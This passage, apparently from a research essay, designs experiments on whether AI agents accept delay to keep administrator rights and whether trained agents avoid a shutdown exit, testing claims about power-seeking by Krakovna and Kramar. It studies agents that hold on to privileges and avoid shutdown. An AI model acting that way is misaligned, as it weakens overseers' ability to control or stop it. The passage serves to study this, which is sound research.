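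Researchers could vary the length of the slower route to measure how much delay the agent accepts to keep its options. An agent that responds to the structure of its environment should accept a longer route when the loss is permanent, and an even longer one when more of the job remains. If it doesn't need administrator rights for the rest of the job, it shouldn't accept any delay to keep them. An agent that has only learned to be wary of the word "permanent" would probably take the slower route just as often whether or not it needed the rights. To reliably detect a difference between taking the slower route in 50 per cent of runs and in 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 independent runs of each version.

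This would test how an agent with a given goal responds to an irreversible step, but not the claim about most goals. To test that claim, researchers could train hundreds of agents in a small game, with the same rewards but different random starting points, and then put each in a new area with nine places to settle and a shutdown exit. If training produced a random goal from those compatible with the rewards, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, at least 90 per cent of sufficiently patient agents should stay on, leaving ties aside. If nearly all the agents did the same thing, whether staying on or shutting down, the training method would be determining the goal, and we could predict little about the next agent's behaviour from the number of places to settle.
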